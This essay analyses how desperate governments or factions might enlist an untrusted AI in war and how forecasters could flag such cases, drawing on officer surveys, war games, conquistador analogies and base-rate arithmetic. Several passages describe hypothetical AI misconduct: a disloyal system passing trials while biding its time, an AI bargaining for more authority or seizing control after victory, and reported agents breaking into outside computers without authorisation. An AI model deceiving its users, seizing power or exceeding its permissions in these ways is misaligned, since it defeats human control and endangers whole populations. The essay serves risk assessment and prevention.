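An army may rely on AI even if its operators are reluctant. Early reports from Gaza claimed that Israeli operators approved targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. A desperate leader could likewise lower the level of confidence required of everyone below him, and his operators' doubts would matter only if they were willing to disobey.

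### Officers who approve what they don't trust

The people who would advise a leader to use such a system are more like senior officers than cadets. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. Each officer read nine randomly varied descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent and rated how much they trusted it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

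| Feature of the AI | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| Highest risk to civilians | 0.47 |

Risk to civilians had by far the largest effect on trust in the AI. Raising civilian casualties from the lowest level to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, while raising the AI's contribution to the mission from medium to high increased it by only 0.05. This is reassuring about American officers in a war they aren't losing. A junta whose members expect to be executed might reverse those priorities, but the survey didn't test that.

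Trust may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a survey that finds low trust can't rule out enlistment. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust. One officer in the war college survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future and had to be weighed accordingly.

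A war game comes closer to the decision to turn to an untrusted AI. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and asked them to advise the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Each team had to recommend rules for using the navy's new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained.

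Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, which is surprising because one would expect experts to give a less accurate weapon less freedom. But 48 teams is a small sample. If half heard that the weapon was accurate and half that it wasn't, a difference of less than about 28 percentage points in how often they chose an action could easily be due to chance. So the teams may have been somewhat more careful with the less accurate weapon without the experiment detecting it.

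In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The teams then had to plan a response. Their responses depended on whether China wanted to escalate, so they were paying attention to the scenario.

### What players with nothing at stake can't show

Participants in these experiments did not risk prison if they chose badly, as a desperate leader might. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. In the war game, the president instructed the teams to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, which is nearly the opposite of what a desperate leader would prioritize.

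Also, the only way the AI systems in these studies could fail was by being inaccurate. An inaccurate system makes mistakes throughout a war, so its user has a chance to notice and stop relying on it, whereas a disloyal system might perform perfectly until it no longer needed its user. People could be cautious about one of these dangers and careless about the other.

A more useful experiment would vary the players' situation as well as the AI. Researchers could give every player real money and tell half of them that they will lose all of it unless they win. They could then offer an AI ally that improves the chance of winning but sometimes takes everyone's money, including that of people outside the game. If the players facing that loss accepted the AI much more often, and cared less about how often it took everyone's money, the result would support the theory that a leader facing ruin gives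 less weight to the danger of catastrophe, although only money would be at stake in the game.

Researchers could have language models play the desperate leaders instead, but they would first have to check the models against real people, and few people are in the relevant position. Lamparth and colleagues tried three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, as players in their war game. The models' choices matched the human teams' on about half of the possible actions. But whether the simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their discussions were implausibly harmonious. Newer models may be better at this.

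### Cortés, Pizarro and their local allies

History offers better evidence of what happens when real factions, with their lives at stake, ally with a stranger they can't control. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from the European conquests of the early sixteenth century that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology to take over the world. A moderate advantage might be enough if the AI could recruit one group of people against another.

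Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards made up around 1% of their side. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor, and later ruled through local puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men and help from local allies.

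Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, taught them to use it and gone home, Kokotajlo thinks those warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned in earlier conquests, including a sense of which promises they could break and when. By analogy, he imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, then find that the advisers have become the real rulers.

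Critics replied that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories of the conquests, he withdrew that limit.

Kokotajlo's best evidence against the objection is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. But Afonso sought to take ports rather than empires, and he could attack them from the sea with superior ships. A defender might add that even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of Aztec power, the Spaniards would still have started at an enormous disadvantage. That argument assumes power falls in proportion to population, but an empire that loses its commanders, harvest and line of succession at once may be unable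 to act at all.

Focusing on successful conquests also creates a selection problem. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but some of those failures are famous. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The conquests show that a small force *can* win in this way, but not how often it does.

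The disease objection damages Kokotajlo's argument, because it would mean that an AI could follow the conquistadors' example only in a world already in disorder. It matters much less for a forecast about desperate factions, since they are most common in disordered times.

It is unclear whether the conquistadors' allies were desperate. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, who lived in a group of city-states east of the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling, but the Aztecs had never ruled it. They had surrounded it and cut off its trade in salt and cotton, yet it had held out for decades. Its armies fought Cortés in September 1519 before its leaders decided that he would be more useful as an ally.

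The Tlaxcalans had a chance to reconsider the following summer, when the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses. The surviving Spaniards retreated to Tlaxcala, many of them wounded, and the Tlaxcalans could probably have killed them. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to join the Aztecs, but the other leaders overruled him. The Tlaxcalans were under pressure but not facing immediate ruin, and they kept the alliance when the Spaniards were at their weakest.

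By then the Tlaxcalans knew a good deal about the Spaniards. They had fought against them and beside them, and had joined them in the massacre at Cholula. But they couldn't know how many more Spaniards would come. Kokotajlo points out that Spain later broke its treaties with its allies and took control of the whole region. But the Tlaxcalans kept valuable privileges under Spanish rule, so they may have done better than if the Aztecs had finally beaten them.

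Peru provides a closer parallel to a desperate leader. Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa just after Atahualpa had won a civil war against the previous emperor, Huáscar. Atahualpa's generals had killed many of Huáscar's relatives, and Manco Inca, one of the surviving princes, had been hiding from them. He joined Pizarro in 1533, and the Spaniards made him emperor. He had good reason to fear that the generals would kill him if they kept control of the capital, and he knew far less about the Spaniards than the Tlaxcalans did. Within three years he was leading a rebellion against the Spaniards. The rebels destroyed several Spanish columns but failed to retake the capital.

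Tlaxcala's choice doesn't fit the theory of desperation, although Manco's does. A forecaster in 1519 who watched only for leaders facing ruin would have missed the most important alliance. Factions that hate a stronger neighbour and think they can manage a new ally may be as willing to enlist an AI as those about to be destroyed.

### Why the bargain is hard to keep

Both alliances failed for a reason that political scientists use to explain wars. Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a deal both would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to agree if they have different estimates of who would win, or if either expects the other to break the deal later. The second problem is particularly severe when one side's power is growing, because that side will later find the terms it accepted too generous to its rival.

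Goldstein applies this to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. He expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which would make promises between the two sides hard to believe. He also thinks AI systems might fight their first war inside a state with weak institutions, since such states are especially vulnerable to civil war.

The same problem would arise between an AI and a faction that enlisted it. Suppose a general promises an AI a tenth of the country's computing power if it wins the war for him. During the war each needs the other, because the AI can plan attacks but the soldiers take orders only from the general. The general should expect that after victory the AI may control the networks and much of the army's equipment, and could take half or all of the computing power. But the AI should also expect that he might switch it off as soon as he has won,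 so it has reason to ask for more authority before the war ends.

Goldstein's argument assumes that an AI has goals of its own and can reason about what others will do. If the AI is merely unreliable, the general's problem is closer to that of a commander with a faulty weapon. The general is unlikely to know which kind of AI he has, whereas the German officials who let Lenin cross their country knew what he wanted.

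### How a losing side could get a capable system

A government or faction could acquire an AI in several ways, each of which leaves different things in doubt.

| Route | Who could use it | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving more authority to a system the army already uses | Governments with advanced armed forces | How it would behave without human approval |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Anyone with enough computers and engineers | Whether it is good enough to win |
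| Stealing a system | A strong intelligence service or a disloyal insider | Whether the thief can control it without its developer's help |
| Receiving one from a foreign patron | Allied governments and rebel groups | Whether the patron has kept secret access |
| Accepting an offer from the system itself | Anyone it can contact | Whether the offer is genuine, and what the system wants |

The first route is the quickest, and several armed forces have already taken early steps along it. Kahn and colleagues describe AI systems that combine battlefield data for Ukraine and recommend targets for Israel. An army corps using the American Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq. These systems only advise people, but a government whose staff officers were deserting could use them to keep choosing targets as long as 20 of the right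 people stayed.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so others can run and alter them. In autumn 2026 the best open-weight models still lagged behind the strongest closed ones. That lag would matter a great deal to a government fighting the United States, but very little in a civil war where neither side had anything better. Because a faction's enemies can download the same model, it gives a lasting advantage only to the side that uses it better or takes greater risks with it.

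A government or faction could steal a stronger system, but it would still need specialised chips, electricity and engineers to run it. A rebel movement losing its last towns is unlikely to have all three. A patron could supply them along with the system, as Russia supplied troops to Niger's junta. The recipient would then have to worry about the loyalty of both the patron and the AI.

An AI that offered its help could reach a leader faster than any patron, perhaps within hours. But a general who received a message from an AI promising victory would have good reason to suspect a trap by enemy intelligence. The AI would have to prove itself, for example by handing over the enemy's real plans, and even those might be bait. Losing leaders often fear traitors, so some would refuse the offer out of suspicion, even if they were desperate enough to want it.

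### Whether public doubt would stop them

By 2026, the danger of an AI disobeying was no longer purely theoretical. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during security tests. The companies had built these systems and knew them better than any government that might steal or borrow one.

Such news gives a secure government reason to be more careful. But a leader for whom a catastrophe would be no worse than defeat cares only about the chance of winning, and the incidents may make the AI more attractive by making that chance look better. An agent that can break into a well-defended company without permission might also be able to break into an enemy's headquarters.

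The experiments don't clearly show which effect would be stronger. Information about testing mattered to the West Point cadets, and precision mattered to Lushenko's officers. The teams in the war game didn't detectably respond to the weapon's accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who already distrusted AI paid little attention to how well their system had been tested. No participants in these studies were told that an AI had disobeyed its makers, so the results can't show how anyone would react to that.

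A leader who took the danger seriously might still use the system, but with precautions. He could try it on one front, keep it away from his nuclear weapons, or require an officer to approve each attack. These precautions take time, and some make the system less useful. A leader with years to prepare would have time for them, but one whose capital may fall next week would be tempted to drop any that slowed the system down.

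A leader would also learn less from a successful trial than he might think. Suppose a loyal system would pass nine times out of ten, and a disloyal system waiting for a better opportunity would pass just as often. If the leader thought beforehand that there was an even chance the system was loyal, he should think the same after it passed. He would have learned that it could help him win, which is what he most wanted to know, but not what it would do afterwards.

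## How much a warning of desperation says about AI

Suppose a model like the Political Instability Task Force's flags a government. To estimate how likely that government is to enlist an untrusted AI, an analyst has to multiply the probabilities of the four links, each conditional on the earlier ones. Researchers have measured only the start of this chain. In the 1995–2004 test, instability, which stands in here for losing, began in about 7% of flagged country-years. The other three numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

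| Link | Chance | Cases left out of 100,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Instability begins | 7% (measured) | 7,000 |
| The leader fears death or prison | 50% (assumed) | 3,500 |
| A capable AI is within reach | 20% (assumed) | 700 |
| The leader enlists it | 10% (assumed) | 70 |

The result is about one case of a flagged government enlisting an AI for every 1,400 flags. The model raised about 25 flags a year in that test, so at the same rate a forecaster would wait about 57 years on average for one such case.

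A flag is still somewhat informative. Under the same assumptions, enlistment would occur in about one in 5,900 of all the country-years in the test, flagged or not. A flag therefore raises the chance of enlistment about fourfold, as it does the chance of instability.

### Which number matters most

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but some could be much further from the truth than others. The next table varies one number at a time. The ranges are rough judgements.

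| Number varied | Range | Flags per enlistment |
|---|---|---|
| Instability begins | 4% to 11% | 2,500 to 910 |
| The leader fears death or prison | 25% to 80% | 2,900 to 890 |
| A capable AI is within reach | 2% to 80% | 14,000 to 360 |
| The leader enlists it | 1% to 50% | 14,000 to 290 |

The 11% is the rate for the model's top tenth of countries, and the 4% allows for the relatively poor performance Bowlsby and colleagues reported for recent years. The range for access is wide because access depends on whether a downloaded model would be enough or only the best closed systems would help. There is no evidence from real leaders for the last link.

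Enlistment follows one flag in 500,000 if all four numbers are at the bottom of their ranges, and one in 28 if all are at the top. Most of that gap comes from access and use, which political forecasters have hardly studied. Under the original assumptions, even if a model of instability never raised a false alarm, only one in 100 of its flags would be followed by enlistment.

Uncertainty about the last link should also raise the estimate. An analyst who thinks the chance of use is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should multiply by the average, 25.5%, which gives about one case per 560 flags. Nearly all of that average comes from the 50% figure, so she can't ignore it merely because she doubts it.

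The figure for access is also easy to get wrong, because it should be the share of desperate leaders in flagged countries who could get a capable AI, not the share of all governments. The model tends to flag poor countries with high infant mortality, so if a fifth of all governments had access but nearly all of those were rich and stable, the right figure might be 2%. Foreign patrons often help governments in trouble, though, which would raise the figure.

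The chain also leaves out factions, governments already in a civil war, and governments losing to another state. It excludes actors like the Tlaxcalans, who made a dangerous alliance without facing ruin. The estimate of one in 1,400 therefore applies only to a particular kind of flag, and the total danger could be much larger.

### Looking for access first

An analyst could instead start with the few actors that have a capable AI and then look for desperation among them. To compare the two approaches, suppose that in 100,000 hypothetical country-years, instability begins at the 1995–2004 test's rate of 1.7%, and a fifth of all governments have access to a capable AI, whether or not their leaders are desperate. Under the same assumptions as before, there would be 850 desperate leaders, of whom 170 would have access to an AI and 17 would enlist it.

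The instability model flags about a fifth of the country-years. Close study of a leader, using spies, defectors and financial records, should do better. We assume that it identifies 80% of desperate leaders and wrongly suspects 5% of the others. We also assume that a check for AI access finds 90% of the governments that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't.

| Method | Leaders studied closely | Flags | Enlistments caught, out of 17 | Flags per enlistment caught |
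|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability model for all countries | None | 20,100 | 15 | 1,400 |
| Close study of every leader | 100,000 | 5,600 | 14 | 415 |
| Check on access, then close study | 26,000 | 1,500 | 12 | 120 |

Checking access first cuts flags per enlistment from 1,400 to 120, although it misses about three more of the 17. About half of the improvement comes from studying leaders closely and half from checking access.

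Studying every leader before checking access would produce the same final list but require close study of almost four times as many leaders, which no intelligence agency could manage. Timing is another reason to begin with access. A government usually takes months to connect an AI to its forces, and the connection may last for years, whereas a leader can become desperate within days. Analysts could therefore keep a current list of actors with access and be ready to act quickly if one of them began to lose.

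This method's weakness is that it can miss hidden access. A government that has stolen a system, or accepted an offer from the system itself, may leave no trace in procurement records. If the check found only half of those with access, the screen would miss ten of the 17 enlistments. It would still raise only about 150 flags for each enlistment it caught, so an agency that judged it by its false alarms would barely notice the misses.

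Combining two screens also helps less than people tend to assume. Suppose two methods are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent. In the invented set of 1,000 country-years used earlier, with 20 wars, both would flag about 13 wars and 39 quiet cases. A joint warning would be right about 25% of the time, which is still a large improvement on 7.5% for one method alone. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, argues for combining a statistical model with an expert's judgement, but gives a much higher figure under the same assumptions. He reasons that both methods will be wrong only 4% of the time, so a joint prediction of instability will be right 96% of the time. This calculation does not account for the base rate.

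The calculation also needs the methods to make different mistakes. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that the systems overlap significantly in the countries they rank as most at risk. If three systems rely on similar data, an official who sees the same country at the top of all three lists may have only one independent warning. A check on AI access uses different evidence from a study of a leader's fears, so the two should be more independent, though a very secretive government could defeat both.

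Goldstone's advice about disagreements is more useful than his percentages. When a model and an expert reach opposite conclusions, he suggests finding out what is misleading one of them. The Task Force's model repeatedly rated The Gambia as unstable, yet it stayed a democracy from 1970 to 1994. Its government relied partly on profits from smuggling goods into neighbouring countries that used a different currency. Senegal closed the border in 1993, and a devaluation of that currency in January 1994 removed much of the profit. Soldiers overthrew the government that July. An analyst who had worked out why the model was wrong would have known to watch the smuggling profits. Similarly, an analyst who finds a losing leader surprisingly calm should ask what is protecting him and how he could lose that protection.

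### A proposed list of indicators

Public data on whether an actor is losing are already fairly good. *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) describes monthly forecasts of organised violence up to 36 months ahead. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* describes another set of public forecasts, updated monthly and based partly on millions of news articles.

News is especially useful for forecasting conflict in countries that have long been peaceful, which include most of those with advanced AI industries. Mueller and Rauh found that in countries with no conflict deaths for ten years, forecasts based only on past violence were not significantly better than guessing. Adding the topics of news stories raised the AUC to 0.79. Part of the signal was a decline in stories about trade and economics before violence began.

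No comparable public source covers the other three links. The following list is an untested proposal. Its lead times are rough guesses at the time between a sign's first appearance and a possible enlistment.

| Link | Indicator | Source | Lead time | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | Forecasts of violence rise sharply | Public forecasting systems | Months | Governments that are winning bloody wars |
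| Losing | A patron cuts money, weapons or repairs | Budgets, contracts, shipping records | Months to years | Governments that find another patron |
| Losing | Posts change hands without fighting | Maps, videos, local reporters | Days to weeks | Local truces |
| Fear | A court indicts the leader or a refuge disappears | Court records, diplomats | Days to years | Leaders who feel safe at home |
| Fear | The leader's family and money leave | Flight and bank records | Days to months | Ordinary corruption, or a leader planning to flee |
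| Access | The army connects AI to targeting or command | Procurement records, exercises, suppliers | Years | Systems that can only advise |
| Access | Specialised chips or large power supplies appear | Customs data, satellite images | Months to years | Civilian data centres |
| Access | Someone steals a model | Developers' security teams | Days to months | Thieves who want to sell it or study it |
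| Use | Commanders dismiss engineers or officers who object | Defectors, whistleblowers | Weeks | Routine quarrels and purges |
| Use | An order removes human approval | Intercepted messages, sudden changes in the pace of strikes | Minutes to days | Automatic defence against missiles |

Any one of these signs, such as an indictment, is weak evidence by itself. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir of Sudan in 2009, and he stayed in power for another ten years. An analyst should therefore look for changes in several signs at once. Students at the LSE found that sudden changes in a country's politics and economy predicted coups better than its long-run conditions did on their own, and the same may apply here. For example, a ruler who has just begun moving money abroad is more worrying than one who has always kept it there.

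The last two rows come closest to the decision itself, but they give the least warning and depend almost entirely on secret information. The rows on access give much longer warning, and outsiders can check them before any crisis, when suppliers may still be willing to talk and the government has less reason to hide what it is buying.

### Testing forecasts of something that has never happened

Forecasters can't calculate a hit rate for enlistment, because there have been no cases so far. This is also only weak evidence that leaders would refuse. Even if 30 desperate leaders had each had a capable AI within reach and all had refused it, the true rate of use could still be about 10%, since a 10% rate would produce 30 refusals in a row about 4% of the time. In reality, few desperate leaders can have faced the choice, because such systems are so new.

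Researchers could test the method on past decisions that resemble enlisting an AI in some way, such as decisions to use banned weapons. Governments have used chemical weapons many times since 1918, and those decisions, like enlistment, risked provoking something worse than the original threat. But gas doesn't have aims of its own, as an AI might, and leaders have used it when they were doing well, as Iraq did in its successful offensives against Iran in 1988. A model trained on chemical attacks might learn to recognise leaders who expect no retaliation, whether or not they are desperate.

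Relying on distrusted foreign troops is closer to relying on an untrusted AI in one important respect, because the troops can turn on the leader who invited them. In the 1340s the Byzantine nobleman John Kantakouzenos won a civil war with the help of Ottoman troops. He kept using them after he became emperor, and in 1354 they occupied Gallipoli and refused to leave. But a foreign army has a ruler who can make agreements, and other governments usually know something about what he wants. Leaders also invite foreign troops long before they are desperate, as Niger's junta did, so many of these cases would test a forecast of dependence rather than desperation.

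The closest comparison to a desperate government turning to an untrusted AI may be an army's decision to let an existing AI system act with less human approval. Both decisions involve the same technology and some of the same people. But armies usually keep their rules on human approval secret, and a confident army may relax them because its officers approve actions too slowly. Laboratory games avoid the secrecy, but the players have little to lose.

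Each stand-in is flawed in a different way, so a set of indicators that predicted several of them well would deserve more trust than a set that predicted only one. For a fair test, researchers would start with a random sample of leaders, as Prorok's study did, and choose the indicators before anyone looked at the outcomes. People who didn't know what each leader later did would then score the leaders on those indicators.

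Even a large study would leave much uncertain. Prorok's sample had 479 leaders. If 5% of a sample that size chose the stand-in, there would be 24 events. If the indicators caught 17 of those, the measured hit rate would be 71%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The hit rate for enlistment could also be very different from the rate for the stand-in.

Deciding whether a warning was correct is also difficult, even for ordinary conflict. Mueller and Rauh's model raised its estimate of Lesotho's risk during a political crisis in 2014, when gunfire broke out in what some called a coup attempt. The conflict data recorded no deaths, so the warning counts as a false alarm.

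### When rare events justify action

The framework that Mueller and Rauh developed for conflict prevention shows when a very unreliable warning is still worth acting on. An intervention pays for itself, on average, if:

cost of intervening < risk × chance that intervening works × damage avoided

They assume that each intervention costs $1 billion, that a conflict does $100 billion of damage, and that one intervention in four succeeds. A policymaker should then act when the risk exceeds 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 4%. If only one intervention in 20 succeeds, the risk has to exceed 20%. When they applied their forecasts to the period from January 2005 to August 2020, the cut-offs with the lowest total cost were similar, at 4.7% and around 20%.

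With the more effective interventions, a policymaker would have intervened in about 25 countries a month, and only 16% of these interventions would have come just before an outbreak. Yet the published version of the article estimates the savings at $13 trillion, compared with over $1 trillion if interventions were much less effective.

These totals are probably far too high. Mueller and Rauh count a single death from armed conflict after a peaceful month as an outbreak, and most such outbreaks cause far less than $100 billion of damage. The reasoning still holds, because a reader can redo the calculation with smaller numbers and see whether the benefits of acting still exceed the costs.

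The risk that an AI is enlisted after a flag is one in 1,400. If a quarter of interventions worked and an enlistment would do $100 billion of damage, an intervention would be worth up to about $17.5 million. That could easily cover a diplomatic inquiry, a private meeting with the army's engineers or a security review by the AI's developer. With the two-stage screen, the risk after a flag is one in 120, and the limit rises to about $210 million. A catastrophe that spread beyond one country could do far more damage, and the limit would rise in proportion.

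This reasoning counts only the money wasted on a false alarm, but an intervention might also provoke the decision it was meant to prevent, for example by showing a frightened ruler that foreigners expect him to fall. With the figures above, about one intervention in 5,700 prevents an enlistment. If each intervention also had a one-in-5,700 chance of causing an enlistment, it would do as much harm as good. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so when flags are this unreliable, outsiders should prefer actions that are unlikely to alarm anyone.

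They should also prefer actions that would be worthwhile even if AI were never involved. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a dollar spent on prevention could return as much as $103 in countries with recent violence. *Warning Without Response* (Monnier, Benett and colleagues) cites that paper's estimate of $26 to $75 for countries that have not yet had a conflict. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how well prevention works, but if they are even roughly right, spending that keeps a fragile country out of war would be justified regardless of AI.

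### Why governments don't act on warnings

Governments often intervene only after violence starts. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, suggest that false alarms are part of the reason. A model that caught almost 90% of civil wars a year ahead would raise about 12 warnings for each war it caught. Governments could reduce this to about five interventions for each war prevented if they accepted missing more wars, or to three if they waited until a war had started. Mueller and Rauh think this improvement is too small to justify waiting, because a war is much harder to stop than to prevent.

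Waiting would be even worse with AI. A foreign government can still mediate after a civil war begins, but a leader who has given an AI control of his networks may not be able to take that control back.

In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask what makes a warning persuasive, whereas many accounts of failed conflict prevention blame leaders for ignoring good warnings. The chapter opens the book *Warning about War*, which examines warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The book compares the United States, Britain and Germany with the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

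*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) summarises research that found good warnings were scarcer than critics had claimed. Many warnings were vague or hedged. Officials hear warnings from many sources, often with a request for money attached, so they consider what each source stands to gain. They were more likely to listen to someone they already knew, who had been right before and shared their general political outlook. Warnings worked better if they stated how likely an event was, when it might happen and what the official could do about it. In foreign affairs, officials often trusted secret reports from human sources more than expert judgements based on public information.

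A forecaster of AI enlistment would do badly on almost all of these points. She would have no record of successful predictions and no familiar case to compare with the present one. Meyer's example of how much such comparisons help is Macedonia in 2001, where governments acted early partly because they had just seen what happened in Kosovo. Her probability, one in 1,400 per flag, would also sound absurdly low. At 25 flags a year, there is an 84% chance that a decade would pass without any flagged government enlisting an AI.

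That would damage her reputation even if her estimates were accurate. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models this problem for a public agency such as the World Health Organization, which has to weigh getting a response today against being believed next time. A 2013 paper from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, advises campaign groups to be more alert to the damage that "over-warning" does to their reputations.

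A forecaster could do better by warning about things that officials can check. She might say, "This army's targeting system can now fire without an officer's approval, and the president has just lost his promised refuge." That warning may be true on the day she issues it, and it gives officials something to act on, whereas "This government may hand its army to an AI" will almost always turn out to be false. Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* for a clearer distinction between signs of danger and actual warnings. Under that distinction, a country's score on a list is only a sign.

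A persuasive warning can still be wrong. All four conflicts in *Warning about War* happened, so the cases can't show how often trusted, well-connected people persuade governments to prepare for wars that never come. An agency that followed Meyer's advice perfectly could become very good at persuading governments to act on false alarms.

Officials may also accept a warning and still do nothing. Monnier and colleagues blame unclear triggers for action, weak political will and, in many places, the lack of anyone able to respond quickly. To act on a warning about AI, governments would have to decide beforehand who could offer a leader exile, who would contact the system's developer, and which sign would be enough to act on. If they waited until an army began to collapse, they would probably use up the available days deciding.

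### Whether to publish the forecasts

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project has published assessments of countries' risk of mass atrocities since 2015. According to the museum's *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*, the aim is to help governments, civil society groups and others prevent atrocities. A public list of governments at risk of enlisting an AI could likewise reach people whom an intelligence agency would not think to tell. A mediator might then offer a leader a way out, or a chip supplier might check an order more carefully.

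Publication also lets outsiders check forecasters' accuracy. After Thailand's 2014 coup, researchers at Predictive Heuristics announced that they had ranked the country fourth, but they couldn't yet share the report, so readers couldn't check the claim. Secrecy can also hide a system's failures, including from the officials who pay for it.

The case against publishing the list is that people in the flagged country will read it too. Mueller and Rauh point out that a public forecast may change what local or foreign actors believe, which could make the forecast come true or prove it wrong. *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that follows emerging science, adds that publication could reveal the level of risk at which others are likely to intervene. A government that learned this level could try to make its own risk appear just below it. Mittermaier and colleagues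 note that governments already misrepresent some of the data that forecasters use.

The list might encourage plotters even if they learned nothing new about their country from it. In the coup model described earlier, an officer has as much to gain from success as to lose from failure, so he joins only if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance. Suppose he puts that chance at 45%. If a prominent list makes him think that other officers now expect the president to fall, he may raise his estimate to 55% and join. A rival state could react to the list by attacking before the flagged government could connect its AI.

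The most dangerous reader of a forecast could be the leader it describes. If he reads a respected forecast and concludes that his forces will probably lose, he may see an AI he would otherwise have refused as his best chance. He could instead decide to settle, but only if someone offers terms he prefers to gambling on the AI. Telling a leader that he will probably lose is therefore much safer when he also receives a credible offer of exile.

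These harms are mostly hypothetical, and a broad ranking from a university would probably cause few of them. Rulers and plotters usually have better information about their own country than a public model provides. The danger is greater if a powerful government issues the forecast, names a person and gives a date, because readers may take it as a statement of what that government intends to do. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, notes that acting on a forecast, even as a precaution, can make it come true.

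A reasonable compromise would be to publish methods, past results and countries' slow-changing risks, and to share warnings about named leaders or particular AI systems only with people who can act on them. Forecasters could also give an outside body a sealed copy of every private warning, to be opened after two years. Such a copy would have made Thailand's fourth place easy to verify.

Sealed records would still be hard to interpret if the warnings worked. Suppose forecasters flagged 100 leaders who each had a 20% chance of removing human control from an AI, and quiet diplomacy prevented half of the cases. About ten leaders would go ahead, so the forecasts would look twice as high as they should have been. To judge the forecasts fairly, reviewers would need to know which leaders someone had tried to influence, and how, so the diplomats would have to keep records as carefully as the forecasters.
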